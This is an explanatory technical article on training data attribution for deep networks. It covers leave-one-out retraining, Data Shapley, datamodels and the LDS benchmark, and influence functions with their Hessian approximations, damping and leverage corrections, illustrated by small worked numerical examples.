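# Training data attribution for deep networks: influence functions, TRAK and unlearning

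## What does it mean for a training example to influence an output?

Training data attribution is the study of how particular training examples affect what a trained model does. When a classifier labels a photograph "dog", or a language model writes a sentence, an attribution method gives every training example (such as a labelled image or a document) a number that estimates how much it contributed to that output. The prediction or generated output being traced is called the query. *dattri* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists the detection of wrong labels and copyright compensation among the uses of these numbers.

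### How training ties a model to its data

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as θ. Training sets them. For each training example z, a loss L(z, θ) measures how badly the model does on that example; a classifier's loss is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, write the ideal result of training on a set S of n examples as

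θ*(S) = the θ that minimises L(z₁, θ) + L(z₂, θ) + … + L(zₙ, θ).

Computers search for this minimum by gradient descent. The gradient of a loss is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter, and it points in the direction that increases the loss fastest. A training step takes a small batch of examples, adds up their gradients and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. Each example affects the parameters only through its gradients.

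Slopes give a direction, but how far the parameters would shift if an example were missing also depends on the curvature of the training loss, which is described by the Hessian, its matrix of second derivatives. In directions where the loss curves steeply, even a small move away from the trained parameters makes the model much worse on the other examples, so removing one example shifts the parameters little. In a flat direction, removing the same example can shift them a good deal. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, describe this as the "resistance" of the other training points to a removal.

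In a toy example, the model is a single number θ, trained on the numbers 2, 4 and 9 with the squared distance from θ as the loss. The total loss is lowest at the mean, 5, where the three examples' gradients, 6, 2 and −8, sum to zero. If the 9 is removed, the remaining gradients no longer cancel, and θ moves to 3, the new mean. For a network with billions of parameters, no such simple formula gives the new parameters, and finding them by retraining takes about as much computation as the original training.

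Many image generators are diffusion models. In training, a program adds random noise to real images step by step, and the network learns to remove it. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, often guided by a text prompt. A generated image has no correct label to compare it with, which makes attribution harder to define.

### The counterfactual question

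Koh and Liang asked what would happen to a model's predictions if a training example had been absent, or if its contents had been slightly different. The question is counterfactual: it compares the actual model with one that nobody has trained. If a model output function f turns the model's behaviour on a query q into a single number, the leave-one-out effect of example zᵢ is

f(q, θ*(S)) − f(q, θ*(S without zᵢ)).

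In the toy case, where the output is θ itself, the 9 has an effect of 5 − 3 = +2 and the 2 has an effect of 5 − 6.5 = −1.5.

Sign conventions for influence differ between papers. Koh and Liang calculate how the loss on a test point changes when a training example is given extra weight, so an example that helps by lowering the loss gets a negative number. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, give a positive sign to any intervention that raises the measured behaviour, so removing a helpful example gets a negative sign. Below, positive means that the example supports the query output and negative means that it works against it, whatever sign the original paper used.

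We can also ask how an output would change if an example were added or reweighted, rather than removed. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) describes a dataset as a list of weights, one for each candidate example, that multiply the examples' losses during training. A weight of 1 includes the example once, 0 leaves it out, and 2 counts it twice. Removing, adding and reweighting data are then all changes to these weights, and calculus can give the rate at which an output changes as a weight changes slightly. Koh and Liang use this rate to estimate the effect of removing an example. In a loss averaged over n examples, each has a weight of 1/n, so removing one changes its weight by −1/n.

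Slightly changing an example's weight is still a different intervention from removing it. Dropping the 9 from the toy dataset lowers θ by 2, while doubling its weight raises θ by only 1. Li and colleagues tested whether such differences can change the ranking of examples. They used a simple classifier of clothing pictures (logistic regression on the FashionMNIST dataset). Its loss has a single minimum, so they could compute the counterfactual models accurately instead of estimating them. Training examples ranked differently by the effect of removal than by the effect of extra weight, so two attribution methods can disagree even when both are accurate.

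Park and colleagues define a data attribution method as a function τ(q, S) that takes a query q and a training set S of n examples and returns n real numbers, each scoring one example's importance to the model output. The definition leaves open what "importance" means, so even a random number generator would satisfy its form. Park and colleagues judge the scores by how well they predict the outputs of models retrained on other subsets of the data. They measure this with the linear datamodeling score (LDS).

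### Choosing what to measure

The scores also depend on f. For a classifier, the common default is the loss on the query, and another option is the log-odds of the correct class. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) used a margin, which is the model's raw score for the correct class minus its highest raw score for any wrong class. They chose this over whether the model gets the query right because a yes-or-no answer discards the model's confidence.

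The choice of output function can greatly change how training examples rank by influence. In the clothing experiment, Li and colleagues varied only the output function and held the intervention and the training process fixed. A hard margin and the raw class score each gave a very different ranking from the loss. A soft margin gave exactly the same ranking as the loss, because it is a strictly monotonic transformation of the loss.

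The choice is harder for generative models. Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Journey, Not the Destination* that some training images might account for the background of a generated picture and others for the object in front of it. A single score for the finished image combines the two, so they attribute individual denoising steps instead. *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (2024) uses a stricter standard, under which a model trained without the truly influential images should be unable to produce the query image.

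Measuring influence by the loss is a problem for text because the loss depends on wording. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that states the Moon's diameter as "3,475 kilometers". Suppose that without some document it would have answered "3,475,000 meters". The probability of the original words might have changed considerably, so a loss-based measure could rate the document as influential even though the two answers mean the same thing. A measure based on meaning would not count that change, but would count a change to "At least 3,000 kilometers". The paper recommended work on measures of this kind, and the methods it surveyed used the loss.

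### Influence, resemblance and factual support

Similarity to an output is an unreliable guide to which training examples influenced it. Koh and Liang showed this with a classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of two images, a common measure of similarity, is never negative either. A ranking based on it therefore treats every training 7 as helpful for recognising a test 7, but many of them were harmful. The model treated one as so unlike the test image that training on it made the model less confident that the test image was a 7.

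Resemblance is still a reasonable clue to influence. Ilyas and colleagues found that the training photographs with the largest estimated effects on a query usually looked like it. This was true of both the supporting images, which tended to come from the query's own class, and the opposing ones, which tended to come from other classes. Georgiev and colleagues saw something similar while a diffusion model was generating a horse. Once the denoising had determined that the picture would contain a horse, the training images with the most negative scores began to show horses too. Someone judging by eye would have credited images that, by the estimate, steered the model away from the result. In the experiments of *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024), the images most responsible for a generated picture resembled it when the training set was small, but less so as training sets grew.

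Li and colleagues show that a similarity score measures influence under a training procedure that ignores labels. If we freeze a network's internal features and take one gradient step on its final layer to raise the output on a training example, regardless of that example's label, the query's output changes by the similarity of the two examples' features, up to a constant. A picture of a 7 mislabeled as a "1" would therefore keep its similarity score, though its effect in ordinary training could be reversed.

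Influence is also distinct from factual support. Worledge and colleagues distinguish corroborative attribution, which finds a source that supports an output, from contributive attribution, which finds training data without which the output would have been different. A fact sheet written after training ended can corroborate a model's answer about the Moon's diameter, even though it can't have contributed to that answer. It would also corroborate the same answer from any other model.

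The gap runs the other way too, since a document can contribute without stating the fact. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, traced the factual answers of a language model with 8 billion parameters. When the model correctly placed a man's death in Addis Ababa, the passage with the highest score was about a different man with the same first name. For another man, whose native language was Dutch, it was a passage giving his birthplace as Amsterdam. These are estimates, and some high-scoring passages were plainly noise, but Chang and colleagues also found that passages stating a fact were often not the ones that most affected the prediction, a mismatch that shrank in larger models. (They reserve the word "attribution" for factual support and call the causal effect "influence"; most of the literature uses "attribution"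 for the causal effect.)

### This run, or the average run

So far θ*(S) has stood for a single trained model. But training starts from random parameters and shuffles the examples, so two runs on the same data produce different models. *f-INE* (2025) reports that losses on the same test points vary significantly between runs, and warns that data that seems unimportant in one run may matter in another. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) found in its experiments that initialisation caused more variation in attribution scores than batch composition did.

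One can then ask how newly trained models would behave on average without an example, which is the question Ilyas and colleagues studied in 2022. Or one can ask how this particular model would have turned out with the same starting parameters and the same data order. Ilyas and Engstrom separate the two by splitting the expected squared error of a prediction f̂ of the retrained output f:

average of (f̂ − f)² = (f̂ − average f)² + variance of f between runs.

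A better method can shrink the first term but not the second, because the variation in the second term does not come from the choice of data. If the initialisation and order are fixed, the second term is zero, and a method could in principle predict the outcome perfectly.

Someone deciding what data to collect for the next model will usually care about an example's average effect over many training runs. When someone complains about a sentence that a deployed model produced, the complaint concerns one run, and an average over models that were never deployed may be a poor guide to it. Averaging single-run predictions over many random seeds can give the average effect, as Ilyas and Engstrom note, but one cannot recover the effect in a particular run from that average.

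Removing a training example can also have effects that don't show up in the average prediction. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) trained networks repeatedly on a small regression problem and compared the distributions of predictions. Removing one example changed the average prediction at a chosen point more than removing any other. Removing a different example changed the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. This second example would hardly count as influential by the usual measure, which is the change in the average.

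### One example, or a group

Park and colleagues observe that most attribution methods are additive, meaning that they take a group's importance to be the sum of its members' scores. This assumption fails even in the toy model. Removing the 2 and the 9 together changes θ from 5 to 4, an effect of +1, but their separate effects add up to +0.5.

Duplicates cause larger errors. If a training set holds two copies of a photograph, deleting one changes little because the other remains, so each copy has a leave-one-out effect near zero even when the photograph matters a great deal. Gradient-based scores can err in the other direction. Identical copies have identical gradients and therefore identical scores, so a list of the highest-scoring examples may fill up with duplicates. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) argues that ranking examples one at a time ignores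 how they interact and over-counts near-duplicates.

Removing a small group of training examples can change a model's output. Ilyas and colleagues studied this with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 50,000 training images. For each of 300 test images, they searched for a small set of training images whose removal would make retrained classifiers misclassify the test image on average. They estimated that removing 250 or fewer training images was enough for about half of the test images, and that removing fewer than 40 was enough for a fifth. When they retrained without the chosen images, the predicted mistake occurred in more than 90% of the 300 cases.

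## What does retraining show, and how are cheaper estimates scored against it?

Measuring every leave-one-out effect directly takes an extra training run for each of the n examples. Outputs also vary between runs, so researchers train several times with and without each example and compare the averages. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) calls this difference the expected leave-one-out effect.

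Feldman and Zhang (2020) calculated in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* that estimating one example's effect on accuracy with a standard deviation of σ takes on the order of 1/σ² training runs. Doing this separately for each of 50,000 examples, with σ = 0.1, would take roughly 50,000 × 100, or 5 million, runs.

Even at that precision, most effects would be undetectable, because deleting one example out of tens of thousands usually changes very little. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* measured leave-one-out effects on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. Across 1,000 pairs of a training image and a test image, using ten random seeds and five checkpoints from each run, the mean p-value was 0.761. For a typical pair, the effect of the deletion was indistinguishable from training noise in this experiment.

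One shortcut is to train the finished model a little longer without the example. According to the paper on unrolled differentiation, any change may then come from the extra training steps, especially if the original model had not converged. Pairing the runs is a sounder way to reduce the noise. For *LoRIF* (2026), researchers trained a small language model on 1,024 text sequences, then retrained it with one sequence missing, keeping the same starting parameters and data order. Doing this for 50 sequences, with 50 random seeds each, took 2,550 training runs and covered about a twentieth of a very small dataset.

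### Using each model many times

Feldman and Zhang avoided most of this cost by estimating a slightly different quantity. They trained many models on random subsets, each holding 70% of the data. Their estimate of the influence of a training example zᵢ on a query q is

(share of models trained with zᵢ that classify q correctly) − (share of models trained without zᵢ that classify q correctly).

Each model's training set includes some examples and omits others, so every model contributes to the estimate for every training example and every query. The number of models needed for a given precision therefore no longer grows with the size of the dataset. Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 models for ImageNet (a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes) and 4,000 each for MNIST and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes).

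Feldman and Zhang wanted to know why networks memorise odd-looking training examples. They measured memorisation as how much including an example in training raises the model's accuracy on that example. About 32% of ImageNet's training images scored 0.3 or more. Removing these images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by 2.6. In 1,641 pairs, a memorised training image raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by an estimated 15 points or more. These pairs included 1,462 test images, of which 1,298 depended this strongly on only one training image. They concluded that memorising unusual examples helps a model with rare test images that resemble them.

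Retraining supported the estimates. Removing the training images in such pairs from CIFAR-100 lowered average accuracy on the affected test images from 72.1% to 45.4% over 100 runs. This drop accounted for nearly all of the loss in overall accuracy. Training the network once and then retraining only its final layer on each subset was 720 times faster, but it found only 38 memorised images, compared with 18,099 for full retraining.

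Averaging over subsets also gives redundant data a different score. Take two identical training examples and an output that is 1 if at least one of them is present and 0 otherwise. Deleting either copy leaves the output at 1, so each leave-one-out effect is 0. Deleting both costs 1. Now suppose we add one copy to random training sets that contain the other copy half the time. If the other copy is there, the addition changes nothing, and if it is missing, the output rises from 0 to 1. The average effect is

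½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5.

In subsets that hold 70% of the data, the other copy is present about 70% of the time and the average effect drops to 0.3. The effect of 0 is the right number for deciding whether to delete a single file, but it would mislead someone asking whether the photograph matters at all.

### Data Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, came to the same problem from the question of fair payment, for instance to patients whose records train a diagnostic model. They write V(S) for the performance of a model trained on a subset S, and set three conditions for a fair value:

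- An example that never changes the performance, whichever subset it joins, has a value of zero.
- Two examples that always contribute equally have equal values.
- If the performance score is the sum of two other scores, an example's value is the sum of its values for those two.

They show that any value meeting these conditions has the form

φᵢ = C × Σ [V(S ∪ {zᵢ}) − V(S)] / (n−1 choose |S|),

where the sum runs over all subsets S that leave out zᵢ, and C is a constant. The expression "n−1 choose |S|" counts the possible subsets of that size. With C = 1/n, the formula averages what zᵢ adds to subsets of each size, and then averages over all the sizes. This is the Shapley value from game theory, which divides the reward of a joint effort among the players.

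We get the same average if we add the training examples one by one in a random order and record how much each changes performance when it is added. In the duplicate example, only the first copy added changes performance, and each copy is first half the time, so each gets 0.5. The number of models we would have to train for an exact calculation grows exponentially with n. Ghorbani and Zou instead sample random orders, retrain as each example is added, and stop each pass once performance is close to that of a model trained on the full dataset.

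Inspecting examples from the lowest value upwards found the mislabeled ones early in all three datasets tested. Leave-one-out scores worked reasonably well for a logistic regression model, but for the other two models they were about as useful as inspecting examples at random.

### Datamodels

Ilyas and colleagues treated the effect of training data as a regression problem. For a given query, each trained model supplies one data point. The input is a list of n ones and zeros, written 1(Sⱼ), that marks which examples were in the model's training subset Sⱼ. The target is the model's output on the query, f(q, Sⱼ). They then choose the weights w that minimise

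(1/m) × Σⱼ (w · 1(Sⱼ) − f(q, Sⱼ))² + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

The first part is the average squared error over m trained models. The second is a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, since a prediction presumably won't depend on every training example. The fitted linear function is the datamodel, and its weights are the attribution scores. Without the penalty, a fit to 300,000 models predicted new outputs worse than a fit to 10,000 models with a well-chosen λ.

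Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and another 150,000 on halves of FMoW, a set of labelled satellite images. Including other subset sizes, they trained about four million networks in total. This was feasible because each CIFAR-10 network took 17 seconds to train on one graphics processor, and they could use the same models for every query.

On new random halves of CIFAR-10, the datamodels' predictions had a correlation of more than 0.99 with the actual outputs, which were averaged over 100 models per subset. That figure pools many queries, so part of the agreement comes from telling easy images from hard ones, but the relation was also close to a straight line for the individual images Ilyas and colleagues plotted. The datamodels also predicted the effects of deleting chosen groups of 10 to 1,280 images. The Spearman correlation between predicted and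 actual effects, which compares only their order (1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse), was 0.98 for CIFAR-10 and 0.94 for FMoW. These figures also pool many queries, as well as small and large deletions. Ilyas and colleagues did not explain why a simple sum should predict the result of training a deep network so well.

The weights depend on the size of the subsets. Ilyas and colleagues give the example of an image of a plane against a blue sky. A large subset nearly always contains enough similar pictures, so the output hardly varies and no single picture gets much weight, even if together they matter a great deal. Small subsets sometimes lack the whole group, and the regression then divides the group's effect among its members. For an unusual image that depends on a few training images, large subsets work better because they isolate those few. In the duplicate example,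 each copy's weight is about 1 − α when subsets hold a fraction α of the data, so it falls from 0.9 for subsets of a tenth to 0.25 for subsets of three quarters.

### The linear datamodeling score

Few people can train thousands of models to explain one, so most attribution methods estimate scores from one or a few. Park and colleagues compute the LDS of such a method as follows:

1. Draw 100 random subsets of the training set, each half its size.
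2. Train five models on each subset, and average their outputs on each of 2,000 queries.
3. For each query and subset, add up the method's scores for the examples in the subset. The sum is the method's prediction of the output.
4. For each query, compute the Spearman correlation between the 100 averaged outputs and the 100 predictions.
5. Average the correlations over the 2,000 queries.

Random scores get an LDS of about 0, and scores that rank all the subsets correctly for every query get 1. Datamodels do very well because they are fitted to this task. Park and colleagues treat them as a compute-intensive "oracle". The same 500 models can be used to test any number of methods.

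Even so, according to *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025), the LDS takes too much computation to be practical for tuning a method's settings. Image generators require even more. *Concept-TRAK* (2025) reports that training one barely adequate text-to-image model on MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, takes about 8 days on one graphics processor, and the test often needs 64 or more such models.

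Averaging five runs doesn't remove all the randomness. If the variance between runs is five times the variance due to the choice of subset, the average of five runs contains equal amounts of each, and even perfect predictions would reach a Pearson correlation of only about 0.71. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) derives corrections for this noise. It starts with Pearson correlation, where the contribution of the noise is explicit, and converts the result to Spearman correlation by assuming that predictions and outputs are jointly normal. Without some correction, one dataset may have a lower LDS than another only because training on it is noisier.

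Noise also helps explain why the LDS and leave-one-out tests can give such different results. Deng and colleagues compared nine efficient attribution methods on both. For neural networks, all nine did about as well as random scores at predicting leave-one-out effects, but six did better than random on the LDS. Leaving out half the data changes the outputs far more than leaving out one example. In the experiments on unrolled differentiation, the LDS dropped sharply when each subset left out only one example, which suggests that noisy measurements cause much of the failure on leave-one-out tests.

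### What a high score leaves open

The LDS treats the effects of training examples as additive, but in the duplicate example they aren't. With scores of 0.5 each, the predictions for no copies, one copy and two copies are 0, 0.5 and 1, while the true outputs are 0, 1 and 1. If a second output is 1 only when both copies are present, adding one copy raises it only if the other is already there, so the average effect is again 0.5. The two outputs give the same scores, yet deleting one of the two copies leaves the first output unchanged and lowers the second by 1. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) makes the general point that different functions of the training subset can have the same attribution scores, and that a test of the scores alone cannot distinguish them.

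The assumption also puts some methods at a disadvantage. *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* argues that the assumption doesn't hold for methods that match image features, or for the paper's own method. *Concept-TRAK* describes a related problem with attributes that appear in more than half of the training images. Removing some of them may barely change how the model generates the attribute until enough are gone, at which point the effect jumps.

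The LDS doesn't measure the size of the predicted effects, because Spearman correlation depends only on their order. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the LDS unchanged. Adding the same constant to every score also leaves it unchanged, because the subsets are all the same size and every prediction shifts by the same amount. A method could therefore get a high LDS while giving positive scores to examples that hurt the model's performance on the query.

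Finally, the subsets are random, whereas most practical questions concern particular examples. The chance that a random half of the training set leaves out all of 40 chosen images is less than one in a trillion. Yet Ilyas and colleagues found that deleting a few dozen well-chosen images can cause a mistake. A good LDS is some evidence that a method can find such images, but the random subsets used to compute it hardly ever leave them all out.

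### Deleting the top-ranked examples

The alternative is to delete the examples that a method ranks highest for a query, retrain, and see whether the output changes. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) calls one version of this the brittleness test. It counts how many top-ranked examples one must remove to flip a prediction, and a better method needs fewer. Ilyas and colleagues used this test to compare datamodels with ways of choosing images that take less compute. To flip a fifth of the predictions, the best of these needed more than 600 deletions per query, while datamodels needed 40.

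*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* describes the test as standard and runs it on 100 correctly classified queries from CIFAR-10. Only training examples from the query's class are candidates for deletion. Without this restriction, methods that tend to favour examples from that class regardless of their influence could gain an advantage from that tendency alone.

This kind of test takes a lot of computation because the retrained models can be used for little else. Park and colleagues applied it to a model that matches images with captions, using 100 image-caption pairs and retraining ten times for each. This required 1,000 training runs for each attribution method and each number of deletions, twice as many as the LDS protocol needs for all methods together. "Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images" calls such retraining the "gold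 standard" and likewise trains a new image generator for every query and method.

If retraining without the chosen examples flips the prediction, that is strong evidence that they mattered as a group, provided that deleting the same number at random doesn't also flip it. It doesn't show that every example in the group mattered, or that no smaller group would flip the prediction. A prediction that doesn't flip is harder to interpret, because the method may have missed a duplicate of its top-ranked example.

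## How do influence functions avoid retraining?

Leave-one-out retraining, Data Shapley and datamodels all require many trained models. Influence functions need only one, because they start with the effect of changing an example's weight very slightly and extrapolate to the effect of removing the example.

Statisticians developed this idea in the 1970s. The jackknife, a method for judging how variable an estimate is, recomputes the estimate with each observation left out in turn. Jaeckel (1972), in *The Infinitesimal Jackknife*, pointed out that omitting an observation is the same as giving it a weight of zero. He proposed giving it only slightly less weight than the others and taking the limit as the difference approaches zero. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, studied what is essentially the first derivative of an estimator and used it to judge how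 robust the estimator is.

Others wanted to know which observations drove a particular result. In *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, Cook (1977) developed a measure of how much each data point contributes to a least-squares fit. In *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression*, Cook and Weisberg (1980) warned that a few cases can influence such a fit so strongly that it reflects their oddities more than the overall relationship. Their example came from cloud-seeding experiments in Florida. According to Koh and Liang, it had 24 observations and 10 parameters, and work on this scale could focus on exact solutions.

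The approximation is more useful when refitting is slow. *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues, 2019) uses it to replace the repeated refits of cross-validation and the bootstrap, two standard ways to measure a model's error or variability. Koh and Liang (2017) had already applied it to individual predictions of machine learning models, including neural networks.

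### Deriving the formula

Koh and Liang start with parameters θ* that minimise the average training loss,

R(θ) = (1/n) × [L(z₁, θ) + L(z₂, θ) + … + L(zₙ, θ)].

If we give one example z a small extra weight ε, the quantity to minimise becomes R(θ) + ε L(z, θ). Its minimum lies at some new point θ* + Δ, and we want to find the shift Δ. At a minimum the slope is zero in every direction, so

∇R(θ* + Δ) + ε ∇L(z, θ* + Δ) = 0,

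where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the parameters. We don't know the gradients at the new point, but if Δ is small, each one is roughly the gradient at θ* plus the curvature times Δ:

∇R(θ*) + ε ∇L(z, θ*) + [H + ε ∇²L(z, θ*)] Δ ≈ 0.

Here H is the Hessian of R, and ∇²L(z, θ*) is the Hessian of the loss on z alone. The term ∇R(θ*) is zero because θ* minimises the original loss. We can also ignore ε ∇²L(z, θ*) Δ, which multiplies two small quantities. This leaves

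Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

Multiplying by the inverse Hessian H⁻¹ divides the gradient by the curvature in each direction, so the parameters move further in directions where the loss is flat. Koh and Liang credit this result to Cook and Weisberg's *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (1982).

Removing z corresponds to ε = −1/n, which gives a shift of (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*). By the chain rule, the query's output then changes by about ∇f(q, θ*) · Δ. The leave-one-out effect has the opposite sign, so the attribution score is

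score(z, q) = −(1/n) ∇f(q, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

If f is minus the loss on the query, the two minus signs cancel:

score(z, q) = (1/n) ∇L(q, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

Here, a positive score means that removing z would raise the loss on the query. Papers differ in the sign they use and in whether they include the factor 1/n. *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* (2026) keeps the factor and notes that Koh and Liang's formula drops it. Dropping it changes the size of every score but not their order.

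We can treat an edit to an example, such as a corrected label, the same way by moving the weight 1/n from the old version z to the new version z′. The parameters then shift by about (1/n) H⁻¹ [∇L(z, θ*) − ∇L(z′, θ*)]. Koh and Liang used this kind of estimate and found that barely visible changes to training images could alter a classifier's predictions on other images.

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum, so ∇R(θ*) is zero. It also assumes that the loss has second derivatives and is strictly convex. Strict convexity means that the loss curves upwards in every direction, so there is only one minimum and H has an inverse.

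### An example with four numbers

Suppose we estimate a mean from the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, with the squared distance (z − θ)² as the loss. The fitted value is 4. If we remove the 10 and refit, the value becomes 2.

For the influence estimate, we need the gradient and the curvature at θ = 4. The gradient of the loss on the 10 is −2 × (10 − 4) = −12. Every example's loss has a second derivative of 2, so H, their average, is also 2. The estimated shift is

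Δ ≈ (1/4) × (1/2) × (−12) = −1.5,

which gives an estimate of 2.5 instead of 2. All three assumptions hold here, so the error comes entirely from extrapolating. If the 10 has a weight of w and the others have a weight of 1, the fitted value is (6 + 10w)/(3 + w). As w falls from 1 to 0, the slope of this curve rises from 1.5 to about 2.7, but the influence estimate uses the initial slope all the way.

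The error comes from the term that we ignored, ε ∇²L(z, θ*) Δ. When the 10 goes, its curvature goes too. The four losses have a total curvature of 8, and −12/8 = −1.5. The three that remain have a total curvature of 6, and −12/6 = −2, the exact answer. The share of the curvature that an example supplies is its leverage h, here 2/8 = 1/4. Dividing the estimated change by 1 − h corrects it:

−1.5 / (1 − 1/4) = −2.

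Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, apply this correction to larger models. It is equivalent to one step of Newton's method towards the new minimum: fit a quadratic to the loss on the remaining data, using the slope and curvature at θ*, and jump to its lowest point. They trace the finding that this is remarkably accurate for logistic regression to work by Pregibon in 1981. For logistic regression, an example's leverage is

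h = p(1 − p) × xᵀ H_sum⁻¹ x,

where x is the example's list of input features, p is the model's predicted probability, and H_sum is the Hessian of the total loss rather than the average. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) uses the same correction to estimate how adding or dropping a single comparison would change a leaderboard.

The correction hardly matters when there are thousands of examples per parameter, because no single example supplies much of the curvature. It matters more when there are as many parameters as examples. Rubinstein and Hopkins fitted logistic regression to image, text and audio features, then removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training data and refitted. Plain influence estimates typically understated the effects of removal, while the rescaled estimates were close to the actual effects. The two estimates agreed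 under strong regularisation, which penalises large parameters and so adds curvature that remains when examples are removed.

Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Newfluence* that, for a class of convex models with many parameters, the plain estimate is about (1 − h) times the true effect, where h is the example's leverage. Since h varies between examples, the ranking can be wrong too. An example with a large effect may look unimportant because its leverage is close to 1. In simulations with twice as many parameters as examples and weak regularisation, the plain estimates and the true effects had a Kendall's τ (a rank correlation that compares examples in pairs) of 0.88, so about 94% of the pairs were in the right order. With the correction, τ was between 0.99 and 1.00. Under strong regularisation, both methods ranked the examples perfectly.

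Correcting the parameters doesn't remove the error from the chain rule, which treats the query's loss as a straight line. Suppose the query is the 10 itself. Removing it from training raises its loss from (10 − 4)² = 36 to (10 − 2)² = 64, an increase of 28. The influence estimate is −12 × −1.5 = 18, and the leverage correction raises it to 24. The remaining 4 comes from the curvature of the query's loss. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) derives general formulas for these three amounts in least-squares regression. Zou and colleagues avoid the chain-rule error by calculating the query's loss directly at the corrected parameters.

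### Avoiding the inverse

In the four-number example, H is a single number. A model with p parameters has a p × p Hessian, and forming and inverting it takes on the order of np² + p³ operations. For a network with a million parameters, even storing the Hessian would require space for a trillion entries.

However, to calculate the score we need only the product of H⁻¹ and a vector, which we can find using products of H itself with vectors. The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in direction v. Software can calculate this rate exactly without writing down H, and for one training example this takes about as long as calculating a gradient.

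Koh and Liang describe two ways to get from these Hessian-vector products to H⁻¹v. One turns the inverse into a minimisation problem. The function

½ tᵀHt − vᵀt

has the gradient Ht − v, so its minimum is at t = H⁻¹v. The conjugate gradient method searches for this minimum, and each iteration takes one product with the full Hessian, which means a pass through all n training examples. An exact solution can take p iterations, but far fewer often give a good approximation.

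The other way is a stochastic recursion, which later papers call LiSSA. It uses the series

H⁻¹ = I + (I − H) + (I − H)² + …,

where I is the identity matrix. We start with r₀ = v and repeat rⱼ = v + (I − H) rⱼ₋₁, which adds one term of the series at each step. If H is the number 0.5 and v is 1, we get 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching the correct answer of 2. The saving comes from replacing H at each step with the Hessian of one randomly chosen training example, or of a small batch. Each step then costs about as much as a few gradients, however large the dataset is. Koh and Liang average several runs to reduce the noise.

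The series doesn't always converge. With H = 2, as in the four-number example, the recursion alternates between 1 and 0. Multiplying the loss by a small constant fixes this without moving its minimum, but it also makes flat directions flatter, where the recursion converges slowly. With H = 0.01, the answer is 100, but the recursion has reached only about 64 after 100 steps. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) reports that LiSSA typically needs hundreds to thousands of Hessian-vector products and that its random sampling adds error. Newer methods use a Kronecker-factored approximation of the curvature, built from smaller matrices that are easy to invert.

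The order of multiplication also matters. Calculating H⁻¹∇L(z, θ*) for every training example would take n inverse products. Koh and Liang instead calculate

s = H⁻¹ ∇L(q, θ*)

once for the query. Each training example's score is then the dot product of s with that example's gradient, divided by n. One inverse product therefore serves the whole training set, though a new query needs a new one.

Computing the n gradients still takes time. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) scored 10,000 training examples for BERT, a language model fine-tuned as a classifier. With LiSSA and 8 of the model's 12 layers frozen, one query took about 10 minutes on one graphics processor. Storing the gradients would avoid recalculating them for each query, but *LoRIF* describes both storage and recalculation as bottlenecks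 for large datasets.

### Damping and unfinished training

Neural networks break the assumptions because their losses aren't convex and developers often stop training before it reaches a minimum. The Hessian can then have negative eigenvalues, in whose directions the loss curves downwards. It can also have eigenvalues at or near zero, and dividing by these gives infinite or very large shifts.

The usual remedy is damping, which replaces H with H + λI and so adds a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction. With λ = 0.01, the inverse falls only from 1 to 0.99 in a direction of curvature 1, but from 1,000 to about 91 in a direction of curvature 0.001. A direction of curvature −0.005 is now treated as curving upwards. Koh and Liang note that damping corresponds to adding a penalty on the size of the parameters. The damped formula therefore describes a somewhat different training problem,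 and the scores depend on the choice of λ.

Many recent methods also replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix. Zhu and Cangelosi explain that this matrix comes from treating the network's outputs as linear in its parameters, and that it never has negative eigenvalues. It can still have zero eigenvalues, so it needs damping too. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) argues that deep networks don't meet the conditions for defining influence functions, because their Hessians are non-invertible, and proposes a method that doesn't use the Hessian.

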